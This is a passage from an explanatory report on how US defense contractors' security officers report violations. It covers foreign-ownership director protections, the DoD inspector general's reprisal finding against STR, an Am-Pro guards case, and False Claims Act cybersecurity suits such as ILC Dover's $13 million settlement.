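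Section 117.11 sets qualifications for outside directors but leaves the terms of appointment and removal to each agreement. In 2018, the foreign shareholder typically nominated them and the government approved them, according to the Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018). The agency also said it would withdraw its approval from any outside director or proxy holder who failed in their duties, if national security required it. Under most agreements, they served for five years or for as long as the agreement lasted, and then needed a new nomination. A director who wants to be renominated may have reason to stay on good terms with the shareholder, even if the agreement strictly limits removal.

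### What they must report

Proxy holders have a duty to use their "best efforts", which DCSA's template defines by putting the US national interest first. The interests of the company and its shareholders come second, and only where the two do not conflict. The template then imposes several duties to report:

- Proxy holders must immediately tell DCSA about any communication from the shareholder that they consider an attempt at forbidden influence.
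- Each member of the security committee must try to ensure that DCSA learns of any known violation, or attempted violation, of the agreement, the NISPOM rule, export control law or the security terms of a contract.
- All parties, including the foreign parent, must promptly report any instance in which someone *may* have violated the agreement.

The second of these duties also applies explicitly to the FSO. An FSO at a company with a proxy agreement can cite a sentence that requires "best efforts" to ensure that DCSA is told, while other FSOs must argue from several parts of the NISPOM rule that they have a personal duty to report over management's objection. The duty is still limited, because the FSO is not a party to the agreement and a manager who disputes that a violation occurred can also dispute that it is "known".

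The company must also report to DCSA each year on how it has carried out the agreement. The committee's chairman submits the report under § 117.11, while the template has the chairman and the chief executive submit it jointly. The report must describe every act of noncompliance, intentional or not, and what the company did to prevent another. The template also calls for a list of the company's foreign creditors and main foreign sources of income, a summary of any transfers of classified or export-controlled information to the owner's group, and a statement that someone has reviewed the records of visits and communications with the group.

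The report must explain any change in key management, including the FSO, so a foreign-owned company under one of these agreements has to tell DCSA why it replaced its FSO. An American-owned company does not have to do this. Having the chief executive sign as well may make the report harder for management to disown, but it also lets management influence how the report describes management's own failings.

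DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to review the company's compliance. Under the template, the FSO, the chief executive and the shareholder also attend. The shareholder's presence may discourage frank criticism, but the template does not bar a proxy holder from calling DCSA afterward.

### An FSO the company cannot remove alone

Under § 117.11, the chairman of the security committee "must concur with the appointment and replacement of FSOs selected by management". The template also requires the company to notify the chairman before removing the FSO. The FSO attends committee meetings as principal adviser and works under the committee's authority.

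If an FSO believes a classified file has been compromised and the senior management official disagrees, an FSO at a company with a security committee can take the dispute to directors who have a duty to ensure that DCSA learns of violations. The official also needs the chairman's agreement to replace the FSO, whereas an official at an ordinary contractor can do so alone. But a chairman who trusts the chief executive may consent, and neither the regulation nor the template stops management from cutting the FSO's pay or budget.

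Proxy holders are better protected still, as a comparison with an ordinary FSO makes clear.

| | Proxy holder under DCSA's template | Ordinary FSO |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Shareholder nominates the first ones, later ones come from remaining proxy holders; DCSA approves | The senior management official appoints; the government decides on the clearance |
| Ties to the company | No earlier ties allowed | Must be an employee |
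| Removal | Only for serious fault, or with DCSA's permission | The company decides and reports the change afterwards |
| Pay | From the company, on terms fixed for the period of service | From the company, with no such protection in the NISPOM rule |
| Power over management | Can appoint and remove the other directors | None |
| Access to information | Board papers, meetings and what staff tell them | Daily contact with employees and security records |

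The ordinary FSO's only advantage over these directors is access. The template requires proxy holders to meet at least four times a year and to attend at least half of the official meetings they are formally called to. A director who visits four times a year will not see a classified figure in an email or an engineer taking files home. The directors depend on the FSO to notice such things, and the FSO depends on them for protection, so the arrangement works only if they talk to each other.

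These protections also cover few FSOs. If the Defense Department's figure of less than 3 percent was right in 2005, fewer than about 360 companies had foreign ownership safeguards of any kind, and those with only a board resolution did not need a security committee. The government created the protections to keep foreign owners away from secrets, not to help employees report their employers, so an FSO with a domineering American owner does not get them.

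### Do the directors report?

There is little evidence on this, and neither GAO's 2005 audit nor the Defense Security Service's 2018 white paper gives a count of the reports that directors made about owners or management. The annual compliance reports were an obvious source, but GAO found in 2005 that inspectors filed them on paper in field offices and that headquarters did not analyze them for trends. Two inspectors also said they had not held the required annual meeting with a contractor.

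The white paper suggests that the agency was not fully satisfied with the directors. It praised most of them for distinguished careers and a firm commitment to the country, but said they should contact the Defense Security Service "consistently, timely and proactively", for example if they had concerns about the foreign shareholder. Until then the agency had judged nominees mainly by a questionnaire and a résumé. It now planned to review their attendance, have boards evaluate their members, and make approval depend on training. It also expected to reject most nominees who already sat on more than three other boards.

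These plans are consistent with a suspicion that some directors were too busy or too passive to notice problems. The paper describes no case in which a director saw a violation and kept quiet, which would be a more serious failing. It also says that these boards must "serve multiple masters", since a director who put security before everything else could ruin the business the government wanted to keep as a supplier.

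Some companies seem to worry that directors will go to the government. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, Brower and Capito (2025), lawyers at Morrison Foerster, advise space companies on operating under these agreements. One difficulty they discuss is removing a troublesome outside director who may complain to the government about improper control. Their discussion does not show how often directors complain or whether the complaints are justified. It does suggest that the limits on removal have some effect, because a company that could quietly drop such a director would have less need of a lawyer's advice.

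## The reprisal complaint of a security officer at STR

Most security employees have no government-approved chairman to protect them, but one who loses a job over a report can file a complaint under 10 U.S.C. 4701, which forbids defense contractors to punish employees for certain disclosures. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2022) describes a security officer's complaint under this law against Systems & Technology Research (STR), a contractor in Woburn, Massachusetts.

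### The program security officer

The complainant, whose name the inspector general withheld, joined STR on June 5, 2017, and had more than 20 years' experience in security. He was a contractor program security officer, responsible for particular special access programs rather than a whole facility, and STR had a separate FSO. Special access programs are classified programs whose contracts require stricter security than usual. He gave briefings, kept access lists, handled classified mail and dealt with the government customers, chiefly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

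His post also had a firm reporting deadline, unlike the deadlines in § 117.8. The Defense Department's manual for special access programs gives contractors at most 24 hours from discovery to report any security violation to the government's program security officer. A company therefore has much less time to investigate a problem and decide that it has nothing to report.

### A late report to DARPA

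On August 13, 2020, a fellow program security officer of the complainant learned that several STR employees had been sharing their classified DARPA accounts. The next day he emailed his superiors to ask whether the company's security director knew that he intended to tell DARPA, and they told him to wait.

The security officer waited until August 19, then sent DARPA a report that included the instruction to delay. DARPA asked who had given the instruction. The security director denied to the chief executive that he had told anyone to wait and said the officer "sat on it", but the emails contradicted him.

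On August 27, the security manager sent DARPA a new version. It no longer mentioned that an employee had admitted knowingly breaking the user agreement or that anyone had ordered a delay. It blamed the security officers for missing the deadline, and STR said it had fixed the problem by retraining them.

### Eight disclosures

The complainant had been raising concerns since the previous autumn. The security director had asked computer staff to monitor the then security manager because he feared the manager would take company data to a new job. The complainant thought if the director really suspected the manager, he should have told the FSO, who could decide whether the customers needed to know. The inspector general counted eight disclosures in all.

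| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| About October 1, 2019 | Deputy vice president | The director's failure to report adverse information |
| Mid-October 2019 | The security director himself | His failure to tell DCSA about a suspected insider threat |
| August 21, 2020 | Defense Department Hotline | Unreported violations, a mishandled data spill and a false time on a security log |
| September 13, 2020 | Deputy vice president and human resources | 24 complaints about the director, including the altered DARPA report |
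| About September 21, 2020 | A vice president | The same complaints |
| September 30, 2020 | Two DCSA inspectors | The spill, the suspected insider and the altered report |
| October 21, 2020 | Two vice presidents | The danger to his health from a planned office move during the pandemic |
| November 11, 2020 | The chief executive and other managers | A colleague who came back to work too soon after a trip |

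The hotline passed his complaint to DCSA, which opened an inquiry within five days. STR also investigated, and by September 17 two executives had found that the director "exhibits vindictive behavior, holds grudges, disparages people". They recommended keeping him in his post and hiring an executive coach, and acknowledged that some of the security officers might leave as a result.

STR learned of DCSA's inquiry on September 28. Two days later the chief executive emailed colleagues with the subject line "Whistleblower report to DCSA". None of the company's senior leaders knew for certain who had made the report, but many people guessed. The complainant had called the hotline, so when colleagues asked him, he truthfully replied that he had not called DCSA.

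### The move and the dismissal

On October 23, STR moved the complainant from the classified security office, where he had his secure phones and networks, to his own office in an unclassified area. On November 16, the company dismissed him for poor performance. When he asked for details, the deputy vice president told him that he would recall them if he thought back over the past couple of months. STR offered him severance in return for confidentiality and a promise not to disparage the company, but he did not sign the agreement.

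The company dismissed the colleague who had written the first DARPA report on the same day.

### Deciding whether it was reprisal

Section 4701 (numbered 2409 until 2022) protects employees of defense contractors and subcontractors, along with those of grant recipients, according to the text on PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701*. The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is evidence of one of the following:

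- gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract or grant
- a gross waste of the department's money
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

A disclosure can qualify even if the employee is wrong, as long as the employee's belief was reasonable. Six of the eight disclosures qualified because they described possible breaches of the NISPOM, which was still a manual at the time. The other two qualified because they concerned the risk of infection.

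The employee must also have told a person or body on the statute's list. The list includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, courts, Defense Department employees who oversee or manage contracts, and people in the company whose job is to investigate or address misconduct. Before Congress widened the law in 2013, it did not cover subcontractors' employees or disclosures made only inside the company, according to DVIDS's *‘Whistleblower Law’ Gains Momentum* and Federal News Network.

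The complainant must then show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against him, though it need not have been the main reason. Investigators usually infer this from whether the employer knew of the disclosure and how soon afterward it acted. At STR, they treated the company's suspicion that the security officer had gone to DCSA as equivalent to knowledge. Otherwise, an employer could punish someone it suspected of making a disclosure and then claim it hadn't known.

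Once the complainant has shown this, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. STR had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have moved and dismissed him anyway. The investigators considered how strong STR's evidence was, whether its managers had a motive to retaliate, and how it had treated similar employees who had made no disclosures.

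STR had some evidence against the complainant. In October 2017 a customer had complained about his inexperience, a month after the person meant to train him resigned, leaving him the only security officer in Woburn. He admitted to many mistakes on contract security forms, and said he had been working 50 to 60 hours a week. But only one of the seven emails STR produced was from 2020, and it concerned his temper at a meeting about moving offices. He had scored 4.5 out of 5 on his latest annual review and had received every quarterly performance bonus.

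The company's search for further evidence did it more harm. The vice president who decided to dismiss the complainant said he made the decision in late October, and on October 23 he asked the security manager what documentation he had on the complainant. Six days later, the manager sent 22 program managers a survey about the security officers. Seven answered, and only one rated the complainant. On November 4, the vice president told DCSA that government customers were unhappy with the complainant, but two DARPA security officers who knew the complainant's work told investigators that they had raised no concerns. Four days after the dismissal, the security manager asked whether the two men could sue him, and STR was still looking for what one email called a "smoking gun".

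The most telling comparison was among three security officers who had complained about the director. STR dismissed the two whose reports had reached the government and kept the one who had complained only to human resources. Three people are a very small sample, and the security manager offered another explanation. He called the complainant his biggest obstacle and thought a colleague who followed the complainant's lead might be "savable" without him. That might explain why STR kept one officer, but it is not the reason STR gave for dismissing the other two. The manager's example of disruptive behavior was the complainant's email of November 11, which was itself a protected disclosure.

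The case that the office move was a reprisal is weaker. The security manager first proposed the move on September 10, before the complainant's long email to human resources and 18 days before STR heard from DCSA. The inspector general answered that the plan had stalled until the company came to see the complainant as the whistleblower. STR said the move was meant to seat less experienced alternates beside the officers they assisted, but it gave the complainant's old office to his own alternate. STR also sent him to an unclassified office, which was strange because he estimated that 75 to 80 percent of his work was classified.

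The inspector general concluded that both the move and the dismissal were reprisals. STR disagreed and asked for a different conclusion. The investigators amended parts of the report but did not change its conclusion.

### DCSA as a recipient, and reporting as part of the job

In the STR case, the security officer's report to DCSA counted as a protected disclosure. The inspector general treated the two DCSA inspectors as officials responsible for overseeing the contract's security, and also found that the complainant had given evidence in an administrative proceeding.

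This reading comes from an investigator rather than a court, and the same office has read the list more narrowly before. In 2010 John Edwards, an employee of the contractor SAIC, told two government officials about overbilling, and SAIC later dismissed him. According to *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, the inspector general rejected his complaint because one of the officials was not responsible for contract "oversight and management". The statute uses "or", so responsibility for either is enough. The office later told its staff to take a more expansive approach, according to Federal News Network. The STR decision is consistent with that approach.

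An employer can also argue that a security officer who reported violations was merely doing the job. Section 4701 has no exception for such reports, and the inspector general did not create one. The complainant said he felt obliged as a security officer to report wrongdoing, and his two disclosures of October 2019 were close to routine security advice, but the inspector general still counted both as protected. His hotline call and his complaint to human resources went beyond his ordinary duties, however, so the STR case does not clearly show whether section 4701 protects an officer who only files the reports the rule requires.

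Section 4701 also does not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities or about anything the employee discovered while working on such an agency's contract. The complainant also had intelligence customers, but his disclosures about security violations concerned DARPA programs.

### Two years to a recommendation

The inspector general can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. Because the Navy had issued the DARPA contract, the report went to the Secretary of the Navy. It recommended that the Navy consider action against STR and order the company to give the complainant back pay, other compensatory damages and the benefits he had lost.

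The case number suggests that the complaint dates from November 24, 2020, which the table takes as the starting point.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From STR learning of DCSA's inquiry to the office move | 25 days |
| From STR learning of DCSA's inquiry to the dismissal | 49 days |
| From the dismissal to the complaint | About 8 days |
| From the complaint to the inspector general's tentative conclusions | About 22 months |
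| From the tentative conclusions to STR's reply | 14 days |
| From STR's reply to the final report of December 13, 2022 | 69 days |

*The Stats Don't Lie*, a law firm article by Simmons, explains that the law gives the inspector general 180 days to investigate and the agency head another 30 to decide. A complainant can agree to extend the investigation by up to 180 days. The STR case took about 750 days, more than twice the extended limit.

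The Navy does not appear to have published a decision, so it is unclear whether the complainant received any money. Under section 4701, an agency head who finds reprisal can order the contractor to reverse it, reinstate the employee with back pay and cover legal costs. If the agency denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court. Without an extension, the complainant could have sued from about June 2021, but he would not have had the evidence that the investigators later published.

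A favorable report does not guarantee payment. Michael Sandknop, who worked on video production for the Missouri National Guard through Bio-Medical Personnel Services, lost his job after reporting misconduct. According to Government Executive's *National Guard Whistleblower Wins Vindication from Pentagon Watchdog* (2017), the inspector general reopened his case after members of Congress took it up, then substantiated the reprisal in June 2017 and recommended that the Army consider acting against the company. POGO's *Seven-Year Contractor Whistleblower Case Meets a Sad End* reports that after seven years he had received nothing.

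### Two guards and an open safe

The Energy Department has its own rules for its contractors' employees, with a very similar test. Its hearings office applied those rules to Am-Pro Protective Services, which supplied guards to the department's site in Germantown, Maryland. The department's *Initial Agency Decision*, filed in October 1996, describes what happened to two of the guards.

On June 4, 1994, security guards Barry Stutts and Michael Wolfe found an open top secret safe and told their two supervisors. Security rules called for an incident report, but the supervisors did not write one, so the guards told another supervisor. One of the original two reprimanded them the same day for going outside the chain of command. Am-Pro dismissed Wolfe 17 days after the disclosure and Stutts 54 days after it. Wolfe had been a guard there for 16 years.

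Am-Pro said it dismissed Wolfe because he had filled in security checklists ahead of time and left three office doors unlocked. He had done both, but the company had only suspended two other guards who filled in checklists early, and it could not explain why the unlocked doors made his case so much worse. The hearing officer found that Am-Pro had not shown that it would have dismissed him without the disclosure, and ruled that he was entitled to relief.

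Wolfe never filed a complaint, because he thought his own mistakes ruled it out. The decision suggests he might well have won. Few security employees have a spotless record, and an employer that wants to dismiss one can usually find a lapse. How the employer treated colleagues with similar lapses therefore often matters more than whether the lapse occurred.

Complaining internally is not always safe. STR kept the officer who did so, but Am-Pro dismissed two men whose disclosure had gone only to another of its supervisors. Am-Pro filed for bankruptcy nearly three years after the dismissals, as the hearing officer was finishing the decision, which put any payment to Stutts in doubt.

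### When the clearance is the target

STR took away the complainant's office and job but, as far as the inspector general reported, did not try to take away the clearance he would have needed for a similar job elsewhere.

A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), forbids government officials with authority over clearances to deny or revoke one in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, such as one to an inspector general. It has covered contractors' employees since 2018, but it doesn't restrain a manager at a contractor who sends those officials a hostile report. The employee's best claim against the company is probably under section 4701, arguing that the report was itself a reprisal. In the STR case, the inspector general counted as a reprisal any action that might well have dissuaded a reasonable employee from making a disclosure, and a malicious clearance report would surely do that. The company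 would reply that the NISPOM rule required the report, and the outcome would depend on the company's motive for sending it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) concerns an official at the Navy's Cyberwarfare Development Group who recommended revoking the clearance of a person who had reported alleged wrongdoing. According to the inspector general, the department's adjudicators revoked the clearance, then restored it after reading the person's rebuttal. The official had retired by the time the inspector general recommended that the Navy consider disciplining him.

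### How many complaints succeed

The inspector general rarely pursues a complaint as far as it pursued the one at STR. In fiscal year 2021, the office received 1,680 complaints of reprisal or of restricting service members from contacting Congress or an inspector general, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. That year its reprisal directorate closed 23 investigations of its own, 12 of them about reprisals against service members or contractors' employees. It also reviewed 857 cases and settled 29 complaints through mediation.

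More recent totals cover even more kinds of case, including misconduct by senior officials. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 16 completed administrative investigations from April through September 2025. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which uses the department's newer name, the Department of War, counts 15 for the following six months.

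None of these totals separates contractors' employees from everyone else, so they do not show how often contractor employees' complaints succeed. Simmons gives a separate count for one earlier half-year, when 54 of 274 reprisal complaints came under the contractor law and the inspector general substantiated none. She took this as a sign that companies' compliance programs work. It could equally reflect a narrow reading of the law like the one under which Edwards lost.

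The DoW Office of Inspector General lists ten published investigations from February 2025 to early September 2026, two of them about contractors. In one, it found that Honeywell had told a subcontractor to remove a guard who had reported neglected security duties, falsified hours and illegal drug activity. In the other, a government civilian ordered Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to take an employee off a contract after the employee had given evidence against the civilian in a Navy investigation. The office concluded that the civilian had no authority to do this and that the company probably knew it.

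Published investigations leave out employees who settle. The inspector general began offering mediation in late 2017, starting with contractors' employees. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* reports 82 cases resolved this way, most of them brought by contractors' employees. Mediation can give an employee some relief without a two-year wait, but it does not establish whether the company retaliated.

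## The ILC Dover lawsuit by a former director of security

Philip Root, a former director of security at the aerospace contractor ILC Dover, sued the company on the government's behalf. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that he will receive $2.35 million from a settlement the Justice Department announced on November 3, 2026. ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace (together, ILC) agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. By contrast, the security officer at STR waited two years for an inspector general's recommendation, and it is unclear whether he ever received any money.

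### What Root and the government alleged

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) summarizes Root's claims that he warned ILC internally that it was breaking the cybersecurity rules in its contracts, and that the company did nothing to address his concerns and dismissed him for raising them. No court has tested these claims. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports that his complaint also alleged that ILC Dover had "no organizational system" for identifying which contracts involved sensitive information, but that he did persuade management to address this toward the end of 2023.

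He also sued the private equity firm that had owned ILC; Ingersoll Rand, the manufacturer that bought ILC in June 2024; and Gray Analytics, a cybersecurity firm that had worked for ILC. The Justice Department joined the case only against ILC, and only to settle it. The claims against the other three were voluntarily dismissed.

The government's allegations ran from January 2018 to October 2024. Crowell & Moring list the dates for each failing.

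| Alleged failing | Period |
|---|---|
| No adequate written plan describing each system and its security | January 2018 to March 2022, and September 2022 to October 2024 |
| Required security controls not fully in place | January 2018 to October 2024 |
| No plan for fixing known weaknesses | January 2018 to May 2019, and January 2022 to September 2024 |
| No valid self-assessment in the Defense Department's database | November 2020 to October 2024 |
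| Sensitive data stored with a cloud provider whose security ILC had not confirmed | February 2023 to October 2024 |

ILC had heard about some of these problems from outside consultants as well as from Root. The consultants told the company in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that its systems lacked dozens of required controls, according to the government's allegations in Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege that anyone had broken into ILC's systems or stolen its data.

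Ingersoll Rand told Starks that it learned of the matter after buying ILC Dover and that the company was in compliance by October 2024. If so, the new owner fixed in about four months problems that earlier managers had left for more than six years. This suggests that cost or neglect, rather than technical difficulty, had delayed the fixes. However, "in compliance" may not mean that every control was working, because the rules let contractors plan some repairs for later.

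It is unclear whether Root was also ILC's FSO. Arnold & Porter call him its former "Director of Security", while Starks and Crowell & Moring call him its former director of cybersecurity, and none of them mentions the FSO post. A director of security could well be the FSO, but a director of cybersecurity often works in a separate department.

### Rules for unclassified information

The rules that ILC allegedly broke protect sensitive *unclassified* information, such as engineering drawings for a military product. A clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires the contractor to secure its own computer systems that hold such information by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ILC's NASA contracts required a related set of controls.

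These duties do not come from the NISPOM rule. A company without a facility clearance can also owe them, and § 117.8 does not require contractors to report the loss of this kind of information to DCSA. Root's case therefore shows what can happen to a security officer who objects to his employer's conduct, but it is not evidence of how well contractors obey § 117.8.

In both systems, though, the government relies on companies to assess themselves, which is a weakness. A contractor starts with 110 points, loses some for each requirement it has not met, and posts the result in a Defense Department database. The lowest possible score is -203. Based on the consultants' findings, ILC would have scored -59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024 if it had kept the written plans needed to calculate a score.

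### How a False Claims Act suit works

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money. An invoice can be false even if the company delivered the goods, because it may imply that the company also met the contract's other terms. Under the government's theory, ILC's claims were false because it billed for its work knowing that it had not met the cybersecurity terms.

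Carlton Fields' *Recent Cases Indicate Viability of False Claims Act Liability* lists three kinds of knowledge that count as "knowingly" under the False Claims Act: actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A consultant's report or a security director's memo is good evidence of actual knowledge. An executive who keeps sending invoices after receiving such a memo is in a worse legal position than before. This gives executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage people from writing memos.

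A private person, called a relator, can sue under the act on the government's behalf. The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public and the company, and gives the government the supporting evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges can extend it while the government investigates. The government then decides whether to intervene and take over the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone.

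A company found liable can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Most defendants settle for less. Half of ILC's $13 million settlement was restitution, so the company paid about double the agreed loss.

A relator normally gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government intervenes and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calculates Root's share at about 18.1 percent. ILC must also pay $288,000 for his lawyers' fees and costs. The settlement does not impose an outside monitor or any new duty to report.

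The act also forbids employers to retaliate. An employee who proves retaliation can get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other harm. The employee can go straight to court, whereas the STR officer had to complain to the inspector general first under 10 U.S.C. 4701.

ILC agreed to pay Root another $180,000 for claims outside the main settlement. Arnold & Porter take this to be payment for his claim of retaliatory dismissal, which is likely, but Steptoe point out that the public terms do not specify what the payment covers. If Arnold & Porter are right, about 93 percent of Root's money came from the fraud claim and the rest from the retaliation claim. An employee treated the same way who could not show that the company had submitted false claims could then have hoped for only the smaller sum.

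### Who brings these cases

The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud by contractors in 2021. Arnold & Porter counts the ILC settlement as the campaign's 17th and largest, and finds that whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases. On November 13, 2026, the building-products company Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations from two whistleblowers who had sued separately. Including that case, whistleblowers started 12 of 18.

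Many relators had worked in security or computing. Brian Markus, who sued the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, had been its senior director of cybersecurity. He received $2.6 million of a $9 million settlement, according to Defense Daily's *Aerojet Rocketdyne To Pay $9 Million To Resolve Cybersecurity Violations In Contracts*. Covington & Burling recount that the relator against Penn State, a former chief information officer of its Applied Research Laboratory, alleged that management did not address the problems he raised. A former IT employee of Honeywell Aerospace alleged that the company forced her out for raising concerns, according to the National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities*.

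The relators in the Penn State, Honeywell and ILC cases all claim to have raised their concerns with their employer first. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the fear that a reward tempts security staff to skip internal channels. A relator who also alleges retaliation needs to have complained before losing the job, and so has a strong reason to emphasize the complaint.

The count of settlements also leaves out suits that failed and those still under seal, so nobody can tell from the 12 successes how a security officer who sues is likely to fare. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work.

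### When objecting is part of the job

A retaliation claim fails unless the employer knew that the employee was doing something the act protects. An engineer who accuses the company of cheating the Army can usually show this easily. It is harder for a security director to show, because telling management about security failings is the director's job, and the employer can say it took the warnings for routine work.

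Several appeals courts accepted this answer before 2009. The leading case is *Ramseyer v. Century Healthcare Corp.* (1996), in which the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, ruled against a clinical director who had told her superiors about violations of Medicaid rules. She was responsible for monitoring compliance with those rules, so the judges presumed that she was only doing her job. They held that she had given no sign that she meant to sue or to report the company to the government. In *Williams v. Martin-Baker Aircraft Co.* (2004), the appeals court in Washington, DC, applied a similar presumption to an employee of an ejection-seat maker.

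The Fourth Circuit was less strict in *Eberhardt v. Integrated Design & Construction* (1999). It agreed that an employee assigned to investigate fraud must go beyond the assignment, but it did not require an explicit threat to sue. Telling the employer that its conduct was illegal, or that it should bring in lawyers, could be enough.

The presumption has a sensible purpose. A compliance officer may send management a hundred warnings a year, and if each counted as whistleblowing, the company could hardly dismiss the officer for any reason without facing a lawsuit. But the presumption gives the least protection to the people best placed to notice violations. It also gives more protection to those who word their warnings confrontationally. "We have not met 40 of the 110 requirements" sounds like a routine report, while "we are billing the Army for security we do not have" puts the employer on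 notice. A security officer who wants to keep the chief executive's trust will usually write the first sentence.

In 2009 Congress amended the False Claims Act. The act had protected steps toward a suit under it, such as investigating for one or testifying in it. The amendment also protected "other efforts to stop 1 or more violations" of the act, so an employee no longer needs to have a lawsuit in mind. This weakened the reasoning in *Ramseyer*, which depended on whether the employer could foresee a suit.

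Appeals courts disagree about how much of the presumption survived. The Tenth Circuit kept it in *Reed v. KeyPoint Government Solutions* (2019). The case is particularly relevant to the clearance system because KeyPoint carried out background investigations for the government. Julie Reed, a quality control analyst at the company, had reported problems with the investigations to her superiors. The court reasoned that Congress had protected more kinds of acts but still required the employer to know about them, and that Reed had not gone beyond her duties. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed in *Mooney v. Fife* (2024). It held that after the amendment, compliance staff do not have to give their employers clearer notice than other employees do.

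In a more recent ruling, in May 2025, a federal trial judge in Washington, DC, let a cybersecurity employee's retaliation claim against the contractor SAIC proceed, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Former SAIC Cybersecurity Employee Advances Retaliation Claim* (2025). Marselles Jefferson, who had worked for SAIC at a US base in Germany, said the company fired him for pointing out security lapses. The judge found he had adequately alleged that SAIC knew he thought it was billing the Air Force while failing to meet cybersecurity requirements. She did not decide whether his allegations were true. The link to billing matters because it turns a complaint about security into a complaint about false claims.

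Because ILC settled, no judge had to decide whether Root's warnings went beyond his job. A security director who sued on the same facts in Denver would still have to overcome the presumption that the warnings were part of the job, while one who sued in Los Angeles would not.

### LOGZONE's perfect score

The government can pursue these cases without a whistleblower, as it did with LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama. LOGZONE held two Navy contracts with the same cybersecurity clause as ILC's. In October 2021 it gave itself the maximum score of 110. The Defense Contract Management Agency checked its systems and scored it at -170 in February 2024, according to an article on Mondaq. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 in a settlement, which is not a finding of liability.

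A relator uncovered a similar gap at MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company had reported a score of 104 when its actual score was -142, and it paid $4.6 million, according to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*. Both outside assessors and employees can therefore detect this kind of false report.

They are likely to detect it at different companies, though. LOGZONE received only about $682,000 under its two contracts. At Root's percentage, a relator would have earned around $92,000 from the company's settlement, which is little compensation for losing a job and perhaps a career. Few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the proceeds. Rewards therefore work best at companies with large contracts, while assessors can also check small ones if they have time.

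Assessors are also slow. No one checked LOGZONE's perfect score for 28 months, and as with DCSA's security reviews, assessments find problems only at the companies inspectors reach. The Defense Department had planned to require more contractors to get an independent assessment from November 2026, but in July it suspended that requirement and began reviewing the program. Companies must still assess themselves, and until the review ends, the government will depend more on employees to report false scores.

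Root's reward was partly for reporting an alleged failing that officials could have found by searching their own records. ILC Astrospace posted no assessment score in the Defense Department's database for almost four years. No contracting officer looked, perhaps because ILC did some of its defense work as a subcontractor.

### Are the rewards worth it?

The best argument for rewards is that they can make up for what a security officer risks by reporting an employer. Without a reward, an officer who loses a salary can at best hope to recover it later. Root's share could replace many years of pay. Lawyers will also work for a percentage of the recovery, so an employee who has just lost a job can afford to sue. The rewards come from the money the company pays rather than from an agency's budget.

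The settlements cannot show how much the money mattered to the people who sued. Root might have gone to the government anyway, as the STR officer did with no prospect of a reward. But the act also lets the relator pursue the case if officials lose interest. Markus's share was about 29 percent, within the range for cases where the government declines to intervene.

Against this, the process is slow.

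| Defendant | Suit filed | Settled | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2015 | July 2022 | About 7 years | Pillsbury |
| Raytheon | August 2021 | May 2025 | 3 years 8 months | Mondaq |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2022 | September 2026 | About 4 years | Mondaq |
| Penn State | October 2022 | October 2024 | 2 years | Covington & Burling |
| MORSECORP | January 2023 | March 2025 | 2 years 2 months | Department of Justice |

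These figures cover the whole case, and the seal can end well before a settlement. In the Georgia Tech case, two whistleblowers sued in July 2022, and the government took about 21 months just to decide to intervene, based on the dates in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Files Complaint in First Cybersecurity False Claims Act Qui Tam Case*.

Delay does more harm in security cases than in most fraud cases. If a company overcharges for bolts, the government can recover the money four years later with little harm done, but it cannot retrieve drawings stolen in the meantime. Honeywell's alleged failings continued until December 2023, at least a year after the suit against it was filed. But an investigation can prompt a company to fix problems before the case ends. MORSECORP corrected its score after receiving a government subpoena. If the subpoena came soon after the suit, the correction came about two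 years before the settlement. The government can also warn the agency whose data is at risk while the case is under seal.

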